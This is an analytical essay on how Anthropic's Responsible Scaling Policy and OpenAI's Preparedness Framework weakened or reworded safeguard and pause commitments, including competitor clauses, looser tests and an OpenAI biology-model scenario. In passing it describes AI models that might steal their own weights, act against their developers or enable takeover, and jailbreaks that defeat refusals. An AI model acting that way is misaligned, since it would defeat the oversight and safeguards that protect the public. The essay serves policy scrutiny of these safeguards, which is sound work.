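# Lowering Safeguard Requirements When Mitigation Research Lags AI Capabilities

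## The 2023 promise to pause if safeguards were not ready

In a safety framework, an AI developer states which abilities would make its models dangerous, which protections it will have in place before it trains or releases a model with those abilities, and who in the company decides. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. Both companies adopted their frameworks voluntarily and kept the power to interpret and amend them.

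In the frameworks, developers promised to stop training or hold back a release if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability before the matching safeguards were ready. A company that could lose months of progress has a reason to start its safety work early, so the promise might produce work that nobody would otherwise have done. But safety research can run late for reasons that money and effort can't fix, and the company must then either pause or change the promise.

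### The if-then structure

Much of the thinking came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was still called ARC Evals in September 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) contains a worked example about biological weapons. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably already build a weapon that could start a pandemic. The worry was that a language model would give that expertise to people who lack it, for instance by guiding a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. A capability threshold is an ability of this kind that the developer describes in advance.

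A model that reaches the threshold requires two safeguards. First, the company must prevent users, including its own staff, from getting the dangerous help from the model, whether by refusal training, monitoring or limits on access. Second, it must be confident that no malicious actor can steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model and get around every restriction on its use.

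Under METR's rules, a developer that could not prevent misuse would not deploy the model, even internally. A developer with weak security would protect the existing weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security was strong enough. The pause would last as long as the mitigation lag, which is the time between a model reaching the threshold and the safeguard being ready. A developer with both safeguards in place could keep deploying the model. METR thought this desirable because a model able to help with bioweapons would probably also be useful for medical research.

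METR thought the lag could be long in some cases. If a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so quickly lead to a model that could, adequate protection might depend on advances in basic science whose timing nobody could predict. A developer might then commit to an indefinite pause.

### Anthropic's first policy

RSP v1.0 took effect on September 19, 2023. Anthropic (2023) limited it to catastrophes directly caused by a model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. An ASL is technically a set of safeguards, but people also use "an ASL-3 model" to mean a model whose abilities warrant ASL-3 safeguards.

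| Level | Abilities of the model | Protection of the weights | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe (a chess program, a language model from 2018) | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs only, such as weapons information too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for ASL-3 warning signs | Usage rules, refusal training, misuse detection |
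| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states | Expert attempts to extract catastrophic help must fail; automated detection; controls on internal use |
| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2. A later model would count as ASL-3 if it already had the dangerous ability, or could gain it through further work for less than 1 percent of its training cost. Refusal training therefore could not keep a model below the threshold, because an attacker could remove it within that budget. For autonomy, Anthropic listed sample tasks that would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, such as building a simple computer worm. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

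Anthropic committed, in bold type on the second page, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the safeguards for the corresponding level. "Scaling" meant any broad increase in a model's capabilities, through more computing power or better algorithms.

Later in the document, Anthropic said it would test for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware. It aimed to make the tests trigger early, with a sixfold buffer in effective compute before the level of concern. In the worst case, a model just under the trigger at one test would reach almost four times that effective compute by the next, still a factor of 1.5 short of the level of concern.

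If a test triggered and the security measures for the next level already existed, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. Otherwise it would pause training and analyze the model. What followed depended on the result:

- If the test had been too cautious, the company would write new tests, amend the policy and resume.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
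- If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It called the ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two.

Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 undefined in 2023, arguing that a definition written then would not last. It committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and specifically to having ASL-4 evaluations ready before continuing any training run that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. It guessed that ASL-4 would require security that made theft prohibitively costly even for states, which would probably take new research and "multiple years of advance planning". It also expected to need an affirmative case, a written argument with evidence that a model's identified risks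 had been reduced to an acceptable level. The risks in question were that a model would undermine the company's safety measures or cause a catastrophe on its own. When it announced the policy, Anthropic conceded that ASL-4 might need methods that were still unsolved research problems, such as interpreting a model's inner workings well enough to show that it was unlikely to behave catastrophically.

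The risk of delay therefore differed greatly between ASL-3 and ASL-4. Anthropic knew how to build most of what ASL-3 security needed and had already begun, with advice from researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND's scale for protecting model weights runs from SL1, which stops amateur thieves, to SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable states. Parts of the ASL-4 safeguard did not exist anywhere, and nobody could say when they would.

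RSP v1.0 contained one exception. Anthropic could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions "in a situation of extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI itself would help in the defense. The company would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible. A commercial rival with poor safeguards fell far short of this standard, though Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024.

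In a 2023 footnote, Anthropic also ruled out arguing from marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Developers sometimes use this argument to claim that a dangerous model adds little risk once a rival has released one like it. To avoid a "race to the bottom," Anthropic said it would measure the risk of its models against a world with search engines and textbooks but without other advanced AI systems.

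### OpenAI's rules on release and development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated December 18, 2023, covers cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would grade every model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. It would deploy a model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that grade was high or lower.

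Under this scheme, a model was high risk in biology if it enabled anyone with an introductory undergraduate course to create a biological threat. OpenAI would hold back its release until safeguards reduced the risk to medium, the grade for a model that gave meaningful help only to existing experts. Restricting the model to trusted users might be enough. If the model could enable anyone at all to create a known threat, the risk was critical, and OpenAI would have to reduce it to high before working further on the model's capabilities, though safety work could continue.

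OpenAI also promised to harden security by the time a model reached high risk, but it did not promise to halt development if it missed that deadline, as Anthropic did at ASL-3. If security was late for a model that could guide a beginner toward a weapon, Anthropic would have stopped training it, while OpenAI would have kept it off the market but could have continued developing it.

A forecast, however, was enough to trigger OpenAI's rules. In one of its example scenarios, staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model still in training will reach "critical" risk in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training the model until it has safeguards that would keep the risk at "high" or below.

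The framework made no exception for what competitors did, but it left discretion to the people applying it. OpenAI said it would treat a pause as "the last resort (but potentially necessary) option". An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone he designated, made the decision and could do so without the group. The board could reverse him. Changes to the framework went through the same people. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, was glad that the framework existed but judged that it depended on OpenAI honoring its spirit and that the critical thresholds were too high.

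Since April 2025, OpenAI has used only two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a model with High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and requires adequate safeguards before its release. A model with Critical capability could open up new pathways to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development.

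### What a developer should do about rivals

A company that pauses alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. Because of this risk, METR suggested in 2023 that developers write some flexibility into their policies. Such a provision, called a competitor clause, lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones.

METR's version allowed a developer to continue scaling in some scenarios, but only if it believed that the risk from other companies' scaling was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation. While continuing, the developer had to work with governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer, including itself. It also had to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause, that its scaling "is no longer safe", and that AI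 systems, including its own, already posed catastrophic risks.

Having to make that admission would have discouraged developers from using the clause. Few companies want to tell a government that their product may cause a catastrophe, so a developer had good reason to finish its safeguards and avoid the announcement. Anthropic's own exception let the company loosen its rules only in much narrower circumstances, but it did not require the company to call its own scaling unsafe.

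Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has since changed his mind about part of this advice. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he thinks METR's wording overstated how clearly tests would reveal danger. He would now soften the language about immediate and unacceptable risk, though he still holds that responsible developers should not slow down alone.

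### How binding was the promise?

People who followed AI safety disagreed from the first weeks about what Anthropic had committed to. Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at the company who had helped draft the policy, gave the fullest public defense. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and would do best to get that condition written into developers' policies. He also described how the promise could force research into models' inner workings. Once models were capable enough to threaten a takeover, a developer that did not understand them well enough to show they were safe would be blocked from scaling and have to shift resources into that research.

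Some readers complained that Anthropic had never made clear when it would pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and pointed to the sentence in bold on the second page. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that the ASL-3 security conditions were a checklist of things Anthropic already knew how to do, and that he could not imagine the company wanting to scale and being unable to. Hubinger granted that this made it a relatively weak commitment to pause. But the measures had to come before the model, so Anthropic would have to wait if it was late with them, and much would depend on how it defined ASL-4. The exchange led to a prediction market on whether the security commitments would ever cause a pause.

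Others worried more about who controlled the wording. Replying to Hubinger's post, Joe Collman feared that when it counted, developers would "re-interpret the goalposts" and press on with regulators' support, on the grounds that they were doing everything practical. He wanted Anthropic to define the higher levels immediately, because he thought a company that waits gives the impression that it will choose whatever standard lets it keep scaling. He also wanted an externally reviewed argument before anyone relaxed a cautious default. Hubinger called reinterpretation a serious concern and said it was partly why he wanted public scrutiny. But he would not define the later levels early, because nobody yet had a measure of understanding that a developer could not easily game.

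Another commenter in the same discussion read the policies as letting companies break their commitments if they feared losing to a less careful competitor. METR had proposed roughly that, under strict conditions, but it is not a fair reading of RSP v1.0, whose emergency exception required something close to an imminent global catastrophe.

Hubinger was right that the document contained a fairly detailed rule for stopping. The skeptics' best evidence is the amendment procedure, which let Anthropic's board change any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps govern the company. Anthropic had to publish a change before acting on it, but needed no consent from outside the board. Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the original idea, had a similar concern. He estimated in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*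 (2023) that a very good policy could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, but he worried mainly about whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out.

Karnofsky maintains that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He says the aim was to make companies work hard on safeguards because falling short of a published standard would embarrass them, which did not require an ironclad promise. He adds that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He wrote this more than two years after the 2023 policy, in defense of a rewrite he had led. In 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prepared for the British government, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect, which gave readers reason to take it as a promise.

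### Six ways to lower a requirement

A developer can weaken a requirement without deleting it. Doing so does not always break a commitment. RSP v1.0 itself allowed Anthropic to replace a test that proved too cautious, or to move a model from ASL-3 down to ASL-2 if society's defenses against the threat improved. Judging a change fairly requires the wording before and after, the developer's reasons and the critics' arguments. The changes fall into six kinds. The first example below is invented, the fourth comes from OpenAI, and the rest come from Anthropic's (2026) record of changes to its policy.

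1. Move the threshold. A rule for models that help a novice with any step of making a pathogen becomes a rule for models that guide the novice through every step.
2. Narrow the safeguard. In May 2025 Anthropic removed all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.
3. Loosen the test. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six.
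4. Add an exception. In April 2025 OpenAI adopted a competitor clause.
5. Turn a requirement into a goal. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause promise and began publishing roadmaps of safety goals.
6. Reinterpret unchanged text. In its first year under the RSP, Anthropic replaced the sample autonomy tasks without amending the policy, although on one reading the text required an amendment.

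## Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), or RSP v2.0, took effect on October 15, 2024, replacing the company's first policy after thirteen months. Anthropic presented it as "a more flexible and nuanced approach" that kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The company said in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that it had drawn on lessons from the first year and on risk management in other high-consequence industries. All its models were still at ASL-2, so Anthropic was rewriting the ASL-3 requirements before any model had triggered them.

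The new version split each ASL into a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft of the weights. A capability threshold could require one without the other. The last column of the table gives the effect of each change on the requirement. This effect sometimes differs from Anthropic's description of the change.

| Provision | RSP v1.0 (2023) | RSP v2.0 (2024) | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
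|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Passing half of a set of 2–8-hour tasks triggers ASL-3 | Doing a wide range of such tasks is a "checkpoint" for more tests and preparation | Abilities at this level do not need ASL-3 | Loosened |
| AI research | Only a guess at what ASL-4 might cover | A threshold requiring at least ASL-3 security | Rapid progress could outrun safety testing | Tightened |
| Cyberattacks | Within the ASL-3 misuse threshold | Under study, with no threshold | Right threshold and safeguards unclear | Loosened |
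| Timing of tests | Every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | Every fourfold rise or six months of other improvements | Frequent rounds crowded out thorough ones | Loosened |
| Safety buffer | Sixfold in effective compute | Informal forecasts | Science too immature for a precise figure | Loosened |
| Form of the tests | Specified in advance | A written case that the model is well below the threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious | Tightened on proof, loosened on oversight |
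| ASL-3 safeguards | Listed controls | Results to achieve | Room to adapt | Moved |
| Attackers covered by ASL-3 security | Non-state attackers; theft expensive for states | State programs that target Anthropic fall outside | Such a model should add little to their abilities | Loosened |
| ASL-2 security | Includes monitoring for distillation and scaled attacks | Monitoring dropped | ASL-2 models not dangerous enough | Loosened |
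| Internal and trusted users | Expert red-teaming of every deployed form | Access controls and monitoring instead | Safeguards should fit the setting | Loosened |
| Money for a pause | Finances managed to support one | No mention | None given | Loosened |
| Rivals | Exception for an "extreme emergency" | Competitor clause | Anthropic's added risk would be small | Loosened |
| Reports and review | Results shared with the board, and publicly where possible | Capability and Safeguards Reports, internal critique, outside experts, yearly compliance review | Fuller evidence and more feedback | Tightened |

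Anthropic appended a changelog that explained the changes it considered most notable. The changelog left out three of the changes in the table: the treatment of cyberattacks, the money for a pause and the competitor clause.

### New thresholds

Under v1.0, a model that passed half of the autonomy tasks would have needed ASL-3 safeguards even if it could not provide useful help with weapons. v2.0 made roughly that level a checkpoint. When a model reached it, Anthropic committed to run further tests, publish an update on its progress and specify the safeguards for stronger abilities. Anthropic also aimed to "have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 Security Standard by then. It could therefore continue training a model past the checkpoint while the security work was unfinished.

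Anthropic explained that it had chosen the old threshold as a placeholder while it learned more about the threat. Its 2023 policy lends this some support, because Anthropic had already judged there that an ASL-3 model probably could not survive on its own in the real world or get past even simple measures to stop it stealing its own weights. It worried more about a person stealing the model, and about later improvements that might let a stolen copy survive and spread. The change is defensible on those grounds, but it removed the only ASL-3 threshold that had a pass mark.

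Anthropic added a threshold for AI research. A model would reach it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it could speed up the whole field enough to fit two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company estimated that rate as a roughly 35-fold yearly increase in effective compute, by multiplying yearly gains of 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms, and about threefold from improvements made after the main training run. Two years of progress at that rate would be 35 squared, or about a thousandfold.

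A model at this threshold would need at least ASL-3 security. Anthropic expected to require more, including protection against theft by states and an affirmative case about models pursuing misaligned goals, but it put off setting the exact requirements until a model reached the autonomy checkpoint. In 2023 it had guessed that autonomous AI research would be an ASL-4 ability. The new threshold made this ability part of the binding policy for the first time, with a minimum safeguard of ASL-3, one level below that guess.

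By contrast, Anthropic loosened its requirements on cyberattacks. The misuse threshold in v1.0 covered any deliberately caused catastrophe, and experts had to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks before Anthropic released it at ASL-3. The threshold in v2.0 covered only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic put cyberattacks on a list of abilities to investigate, partly because the same skills might help defenders, and promised to test for them either before or after release. Under v2.0, no level of skill at cyberattacks would trigger a required safeguard on its own.

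### Tests and the burden of proof

Under v1.0, Anthropic could continue if a model stayed below the specified test score. v2.0 was stricter because doubt now counted in favor of stronger safeguards. The company had to write a Capability Report arguing that the model was far enough below every threshold, and if it could not make that case, it would act as though the model had crossed one.

In its argument, Anthropic had to cover the most likely routes to catastrophe and show that the tests measured the model's full ability. It would test versions of the model without safety training and give its researchers tools that a realistic attacker could obtain. Anthropic also had to forecast how much the results might rise before the next round of tests.

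However, v2.0 required fewer people to agree. Under v1.0, if Anthropic decided that a triggered test had been too cautious, the board had to approve the amended policy before training resumed. Under v2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, decided whether the case for going ahead was good enough, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before proceeding. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. That is believable, but the change gave the board less power to stop a decision.

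The margin for error also became less definite. Without the sixfold buffer, no fixed margin ensured that a model that narrowly passed one assessment would still be below the threshold at the next. The officer was allowed, but not required, to limit further training of a model just below the threshold.

### Four shortfalls in the first year

Anthropic justified much of this by its experience with the old rules. On the day of the rewrite, it disclosed four ways it had fallen short of v1.0 and said each posed minimal risk.

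Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay gave its teams time to draw out more of the model's abilities, a process called elicitation. So short a delay would not by itself justify doubling the interval between evaluations. Anthropic gave a better reason in the changelog, where it said that testing every three months had left too little time for thorough tests and better methods.

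Anthropic had also replaced the sample autonomy tasks without amending the policy. It thought the new tests were stronger, and v1.0 had described the old tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change. But under one reading, the text still required an amendment. A clearer sentence would have solved this without loosening the policy.

Some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the tester takes the best of several attempts. Anthropic knew both techniques, and v1.0 called for the best ones the company was aware of, so leaving them out was a failure to do required work. It was the most serious of the four because a badly elicited model looks less capable than it is and may never trigger the safeguards it needs. Anthropic had recorded the gaps in an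 internal report. It thought a large underestimate was unlikely and began tracking such omissions.

The remaining shortfall did come from immature science, and it led Anthropic to relax a requirement, though on a small scale. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer, because no technique could predict a buffer with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The 2023 policy did not provide for this situation. Anthropic continued training without waiting for a solution to the measurement problem, disclosed the gap and then removed the sixfold figure. It defended this by arguing that capabilities were still improving smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

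Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. The buffer is good evidence for flexibility, while the late evaluations are weak evidence for it. The missing elicitation techniques suggest a need for better tracking. None of the four findings bears on which security controls ASL-3 should include, which attackers it should stop, or how Anthropic should respond to a careless rival. Anthropic loosened its rules on attackers and rivals as well. The findings also came from Anthropic's own review. In v2.0, it promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year.

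### From listed controls to required results

In v1.0, Anthropic had committed to specific ASL-3 controls. It would sweep its offices for intrusions, set up decoys to catch attackers, require more than one person for sensitive actions, and limit how often each account could query a model. It would keep users' prompts and the model's responses for at least 30 days. Expert red-teamers would spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic trying to get dangerous help out of a model.

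In v2.0, Anthropic replaced most of these specifics with required outcomes. It had to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights, and its deployment safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. It would argue in a Safeguards Report that it had met each standard. It also added a few details, such as an expectation that 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security or closely related tasks.

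The same day, Anthropic included many of the old controls in a description of planned safeguards that it labeled non-binding. The plans included decoy model weights, sweeps for surveillance equipment, and approval by several people before anyone could access the real weights. Anthropic evidently still meant to put these safeguards in place, but it had dropped the requirement to have each of them ready before it trained an ASL-3 model.

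There is a good case for judging safeguards by results, because attackers change their methods and a company can install every control on a list and still be easy to steal from. A standard based on results could also be more demanding than the 2023 list, which Oliver Habryka had thought was so easy to meet that it wouldn't force a pause. If hired experts managed to break in, that would count against the company whatever controls it had installed.

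But how demanding the standard is depends on who applies it. An outside auditor can check whether a company keeps records for 30 days far more easily than whether it is "highly protected". At Anthropic, staff wrote the argument, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer accepted or rejected it. In some industries that use written safety cases, such as nuclear power, a regulator reviews them. Anthropic's yearly outside review would check whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards worked.

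The wording for red-teaming became more permissive too. v1.0 required that experts fail to get information that "significantly enables catastrophic misuse". v2.0 required that realistic attackers be highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophe "relative to other available tools". Anthropic did not say whether another company's model counted as such a tool. It also set no pass mark, because the right one would depend on how quickly it could detect and fix jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards.

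Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which relies on written arguments even more heavily than the October 2024 version, acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It recommends that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), judged that by the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was mostly proceeding whenever it found its own arguments reasonable.

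The new list of attackers narrowed Anthropic's 2023 promise, although the company described it as a clarification. Anthropic had said that even states would be unable to steal an ASL-3 model without significant expense, but v2.0 covered state programs only when they used broad, untargeted methods. Its reasoning fits a model that helps beginners make weapons, because a state has its own weapons experts. The reasoning is less suited to a model that automates AI research, since a state could use the stolen weights to speed up its own AI program. Anthropic did expect to require stronger security at the AI research threshold.

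It also stopped requiring ASL-2 security to include monitoring for distillation, in which an outsider sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. The reasoning is sound for catastrophic harm, because if an ASL-2 model cannot cause it, neither can a copy. Anthropic did not say whether it had been monitoring for distillation.

### What would happen if a safeguard was late

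Version 2.0 kept a narrower form of the pause promise. If a model required ASL-3 security that was not ready, Anthropic would stop training any new model that matched it in effective compute until the security was in place. A delay in deployment safeguards would restrict the model's use but would not stop training.

Anthropic could first try interim measures that gave the same assurance as the missing safeguard but were quicker to put in place. It might block answers on a dangerous subject, hand those questions to a weaker model, or move the weights to an isolated network. If none of these measures was good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. Anthropic expected to need this last step rarely. In v1.0 it had promised only to consider deletion.

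An isolated network may protect weights as well as the finished safeguard would, so using one during the mitigation lag doesn't necessarily lower the standard. The risk is that a weaker measure could be judged equivalent. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that judgment under the pressure of a delayed model, and only had to share their plan with the board and the Trust.

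Anthropic also dropped its promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It would instead rehearse its procedures for a pause and "set expectations with internal stakeholders" that one might happen. Rehearsals are useful, but a company that has not budgeted for a pause has more reason to avoid one.

Version 2.0 also made the deadline for ASL-4 evaluations less clear. The 2023 policy had required them before any training past the ASL-3 tests. In v2.0, Anthropic was still working on the ASL-4 thresholds. One passage required an assessment against those thresholds before Anthropic trained or deployed models above an ASL-3 threshold, but a footnote treated ASL-3 security alone as enough to continue training. Anthropic staff could cite the footnote to justify further training without a definition of ASL-4.

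### The competitor clause

The competitor clause is footnote 18, attached to the seventh item of section 7.1, which covers how Anthropic changes the policy. Commentators correctly cite it both as a footnote and as section 7.1.7. Mowshowitz's quotation is a close paraphrase, with "developer" where Anthropic wrote "actor".

The clause applied if another actor in frontier AI passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without safeguards equivalent to Anthropic's, and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

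If Anthropic lowered a safeguard, it had to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to reduce that risk to an acceptable level through regulation. Because the footnote belongs to the rule on policy changes, Anthropic presumably also had to get the board's approval, consult the Trust and publish the change before it took effect.

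The emergency exception in v1.0 had been far narrower. Under the rewrite, an ordinary commercial rival was enough to trigger the exception, even if that rival had not yet crossed the threshold. The conditions were also easier to meet than those METR suggested in 2023. Anthropic did not have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger or tell the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

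The clause also brought back the argument from marginal risk, which Anthropic had ruled out in 2023. But in v2.0 Anthropic still measured help with weapons against what an attacker could find online in 2023, so a rival's release could not keep an Anthropic model below the threshold. Rivals mattered only once a model had crossed it, when Anthropic chose the safeguards. To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to admit that its model was dangerous and then apply weaker safeguards, which is at least more open than quietly raising the threshold.

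How well the reasoning works depends on the danger. If a rival offers everyone an unprotected model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, would-be attackers will use it, and Anthropic's safeguards on a similar model will prevent little harm. The argument is weaker if the rival's model is still in training, if only a few customers can use it, or if Anthropic's model gives better help. It is also weaker for models that might act against their own developers, because each such model adds its own chance of disaster. Anthropic assumed that the rival's conduct would make the added risk small, and did not require anyone to show that this was true in each case.

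Mowshowitz reads the clause as a last resort for emergencies, and contrasts it with a policy of holding back only if every relevant company agrees to do the same. The word "might" supports this reading. The trigger supports it less, because a single careless developer could meet the condition, and Anthropic could not make others adopt equivalent safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky writes that Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones. That is accurate from October 2024 onward, but it overstates the emergency exception in v1.0.

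Some later descriptions of the earlier policy omit the clause. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had previously committed to reducing its models' risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organization GovAI, summarize the old policy as a set of required mitigations with a commitment to pause. Both descriptions fit the body of v2.0. Its executive summary and changelog also do not mention that Anthropic could lower its safeguards because of a rival.

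## OpenAI's April 2025 clause on competitors' releases

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which included a clause on competitors' releases in a short section headed "Marginal risk". Anthropic had put its own competitor clause in a footnote six months earlier.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires in a capability area if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. Such a system could raise the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's own safeguards could then do less to reduce it. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To make the change, OpenAI must judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk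 of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives a shorter version of the clause. It mentions only a rival that releases a system, while the framework also covers one that merely develops it. The announcement also leaves out two limits in the framework: OpenAI may lower safeguards only in the area where the rival has gone ahead, and it promises to share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's.

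### The four conditions

OpenAI decides whether it has met each condition, and nobody outside the company has to agree. As in 2023, the chief executive makes the final decision after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. He appoints the group's members, and a committee of the board oversees his decisions.

To confirm that the risk has changed, OpenAI would need evidence that the rival's model had crossed a High or Critical threshold and that its safeguards were weaker. OpenAI could run its own biology tests on a public model and try to break the model's safeguards. But it designed those tests for a version of a model that almost never refuses, and it can make such a version from its own models or from a rival's published weights. A closed model's refusals might hide a dangerous ability. OpenAI also could not see whether the rival was monitoring accounts and banning suspicious users.

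Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) say in their GovAI brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, that developers may exaggerate their models' capabilities in public and keep some safeguards confidential. They point out that Anthropic had trouble deciding whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. An outside laboratory could repeat OpenAI's tests on a competitor's public model, but it would have almost nothing to test if the competitor had kept the model in-house.

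Public acknowledgment is much easier to check, since anyone can see whether OpenAI has published a statement. OpenAI did not specify what the statement must contain, such as which safeguard it had lowered and by how much. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard without saying so, outside testers might notice the model refusing less often, but probably not that fewer people were reviewing suspicious conversations.

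The condition on overall risk is the hardest to meet honestly. OpenAI would need to estimate who might misuse its model and whether those people would otherwise have used the rival's. According to Williams and colleagues, the risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They rate the first two conditions as questionable and the last as unlikely. OpenAI gave no figure for a "meaningful" increase, so an outsider could criticize its estimate but could not show that it had broken the rule.

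To show that its safeguards were still more protective, OpenAI would have to compare different kinds of protection. For example, one company's model may refuse more requests while another's staff catch more abusers. Outsiders could compare how well two public models resist jailbreaks, but not how well the companies protect their model weights. OpenAI promised to share information to support its claim, but did not say with whom. It also set no minimum margin, so safeguards only slightly better than a rival's very weak ones would satisfy the wording.

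OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group reviews an ordinary release, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including any public evidence of the safeguards on them. It could therefore accept weaker safeguards because a rival's model had already raised the baseline risk. The group must still find that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it decides what is sufficient. None of the clause's conditions would apply, so OpenAI could lower its standard without telling anyone.

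### A rival with a dangerous biology model

Suppose OpenAI has a new model that can help a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) create a known biological weapon, which OpenAI classes as High capability. Before release, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against misuse and protect the model's weights. It has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and plans to give fuller answers only to vetted laboratories. It is also building a system that checks conversations and blocks harmful ones, but the system will take two more months to finish.

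A rival now releases a similar model to the public. Well-known jailbreaks defeat its refusals, and nobody monitors its use.

A rival's release in 2025 would not allow OpenAI to declare its own model harmless, because OpenAI measures the High threshold against the tools available in 2021. OpenAI also could not use the clause to relax its cybersecurity safeguards or to let its biology safeguards fall to the rival's level.

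Within those limits, OpenAI could change a lot. It might release the model immediately with refusal training that is harder to break than the rival's, and add the monitoring later or in a weaker form. It might open the fuller biology answers to people it has not vetted, or set the monitor to block fewer borderline questions. It might even protect the weights less strictly, because elsewhere in the framework OpenAI uses "safeguards" to include security. That would be hard to defend if the rival's weights were still secret, since a thief with OpenAI's weights could remove every restriction.

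The clause leaves open details that would affect whether total risk stayed roughly the same. OpenAI's release might help few people who wanted a weapon if the rival had published its model's weights and those people knew about the model and could run it. But some attackers might never have found a model that was obscure or hard to use, and they could already be using ChatGPT.

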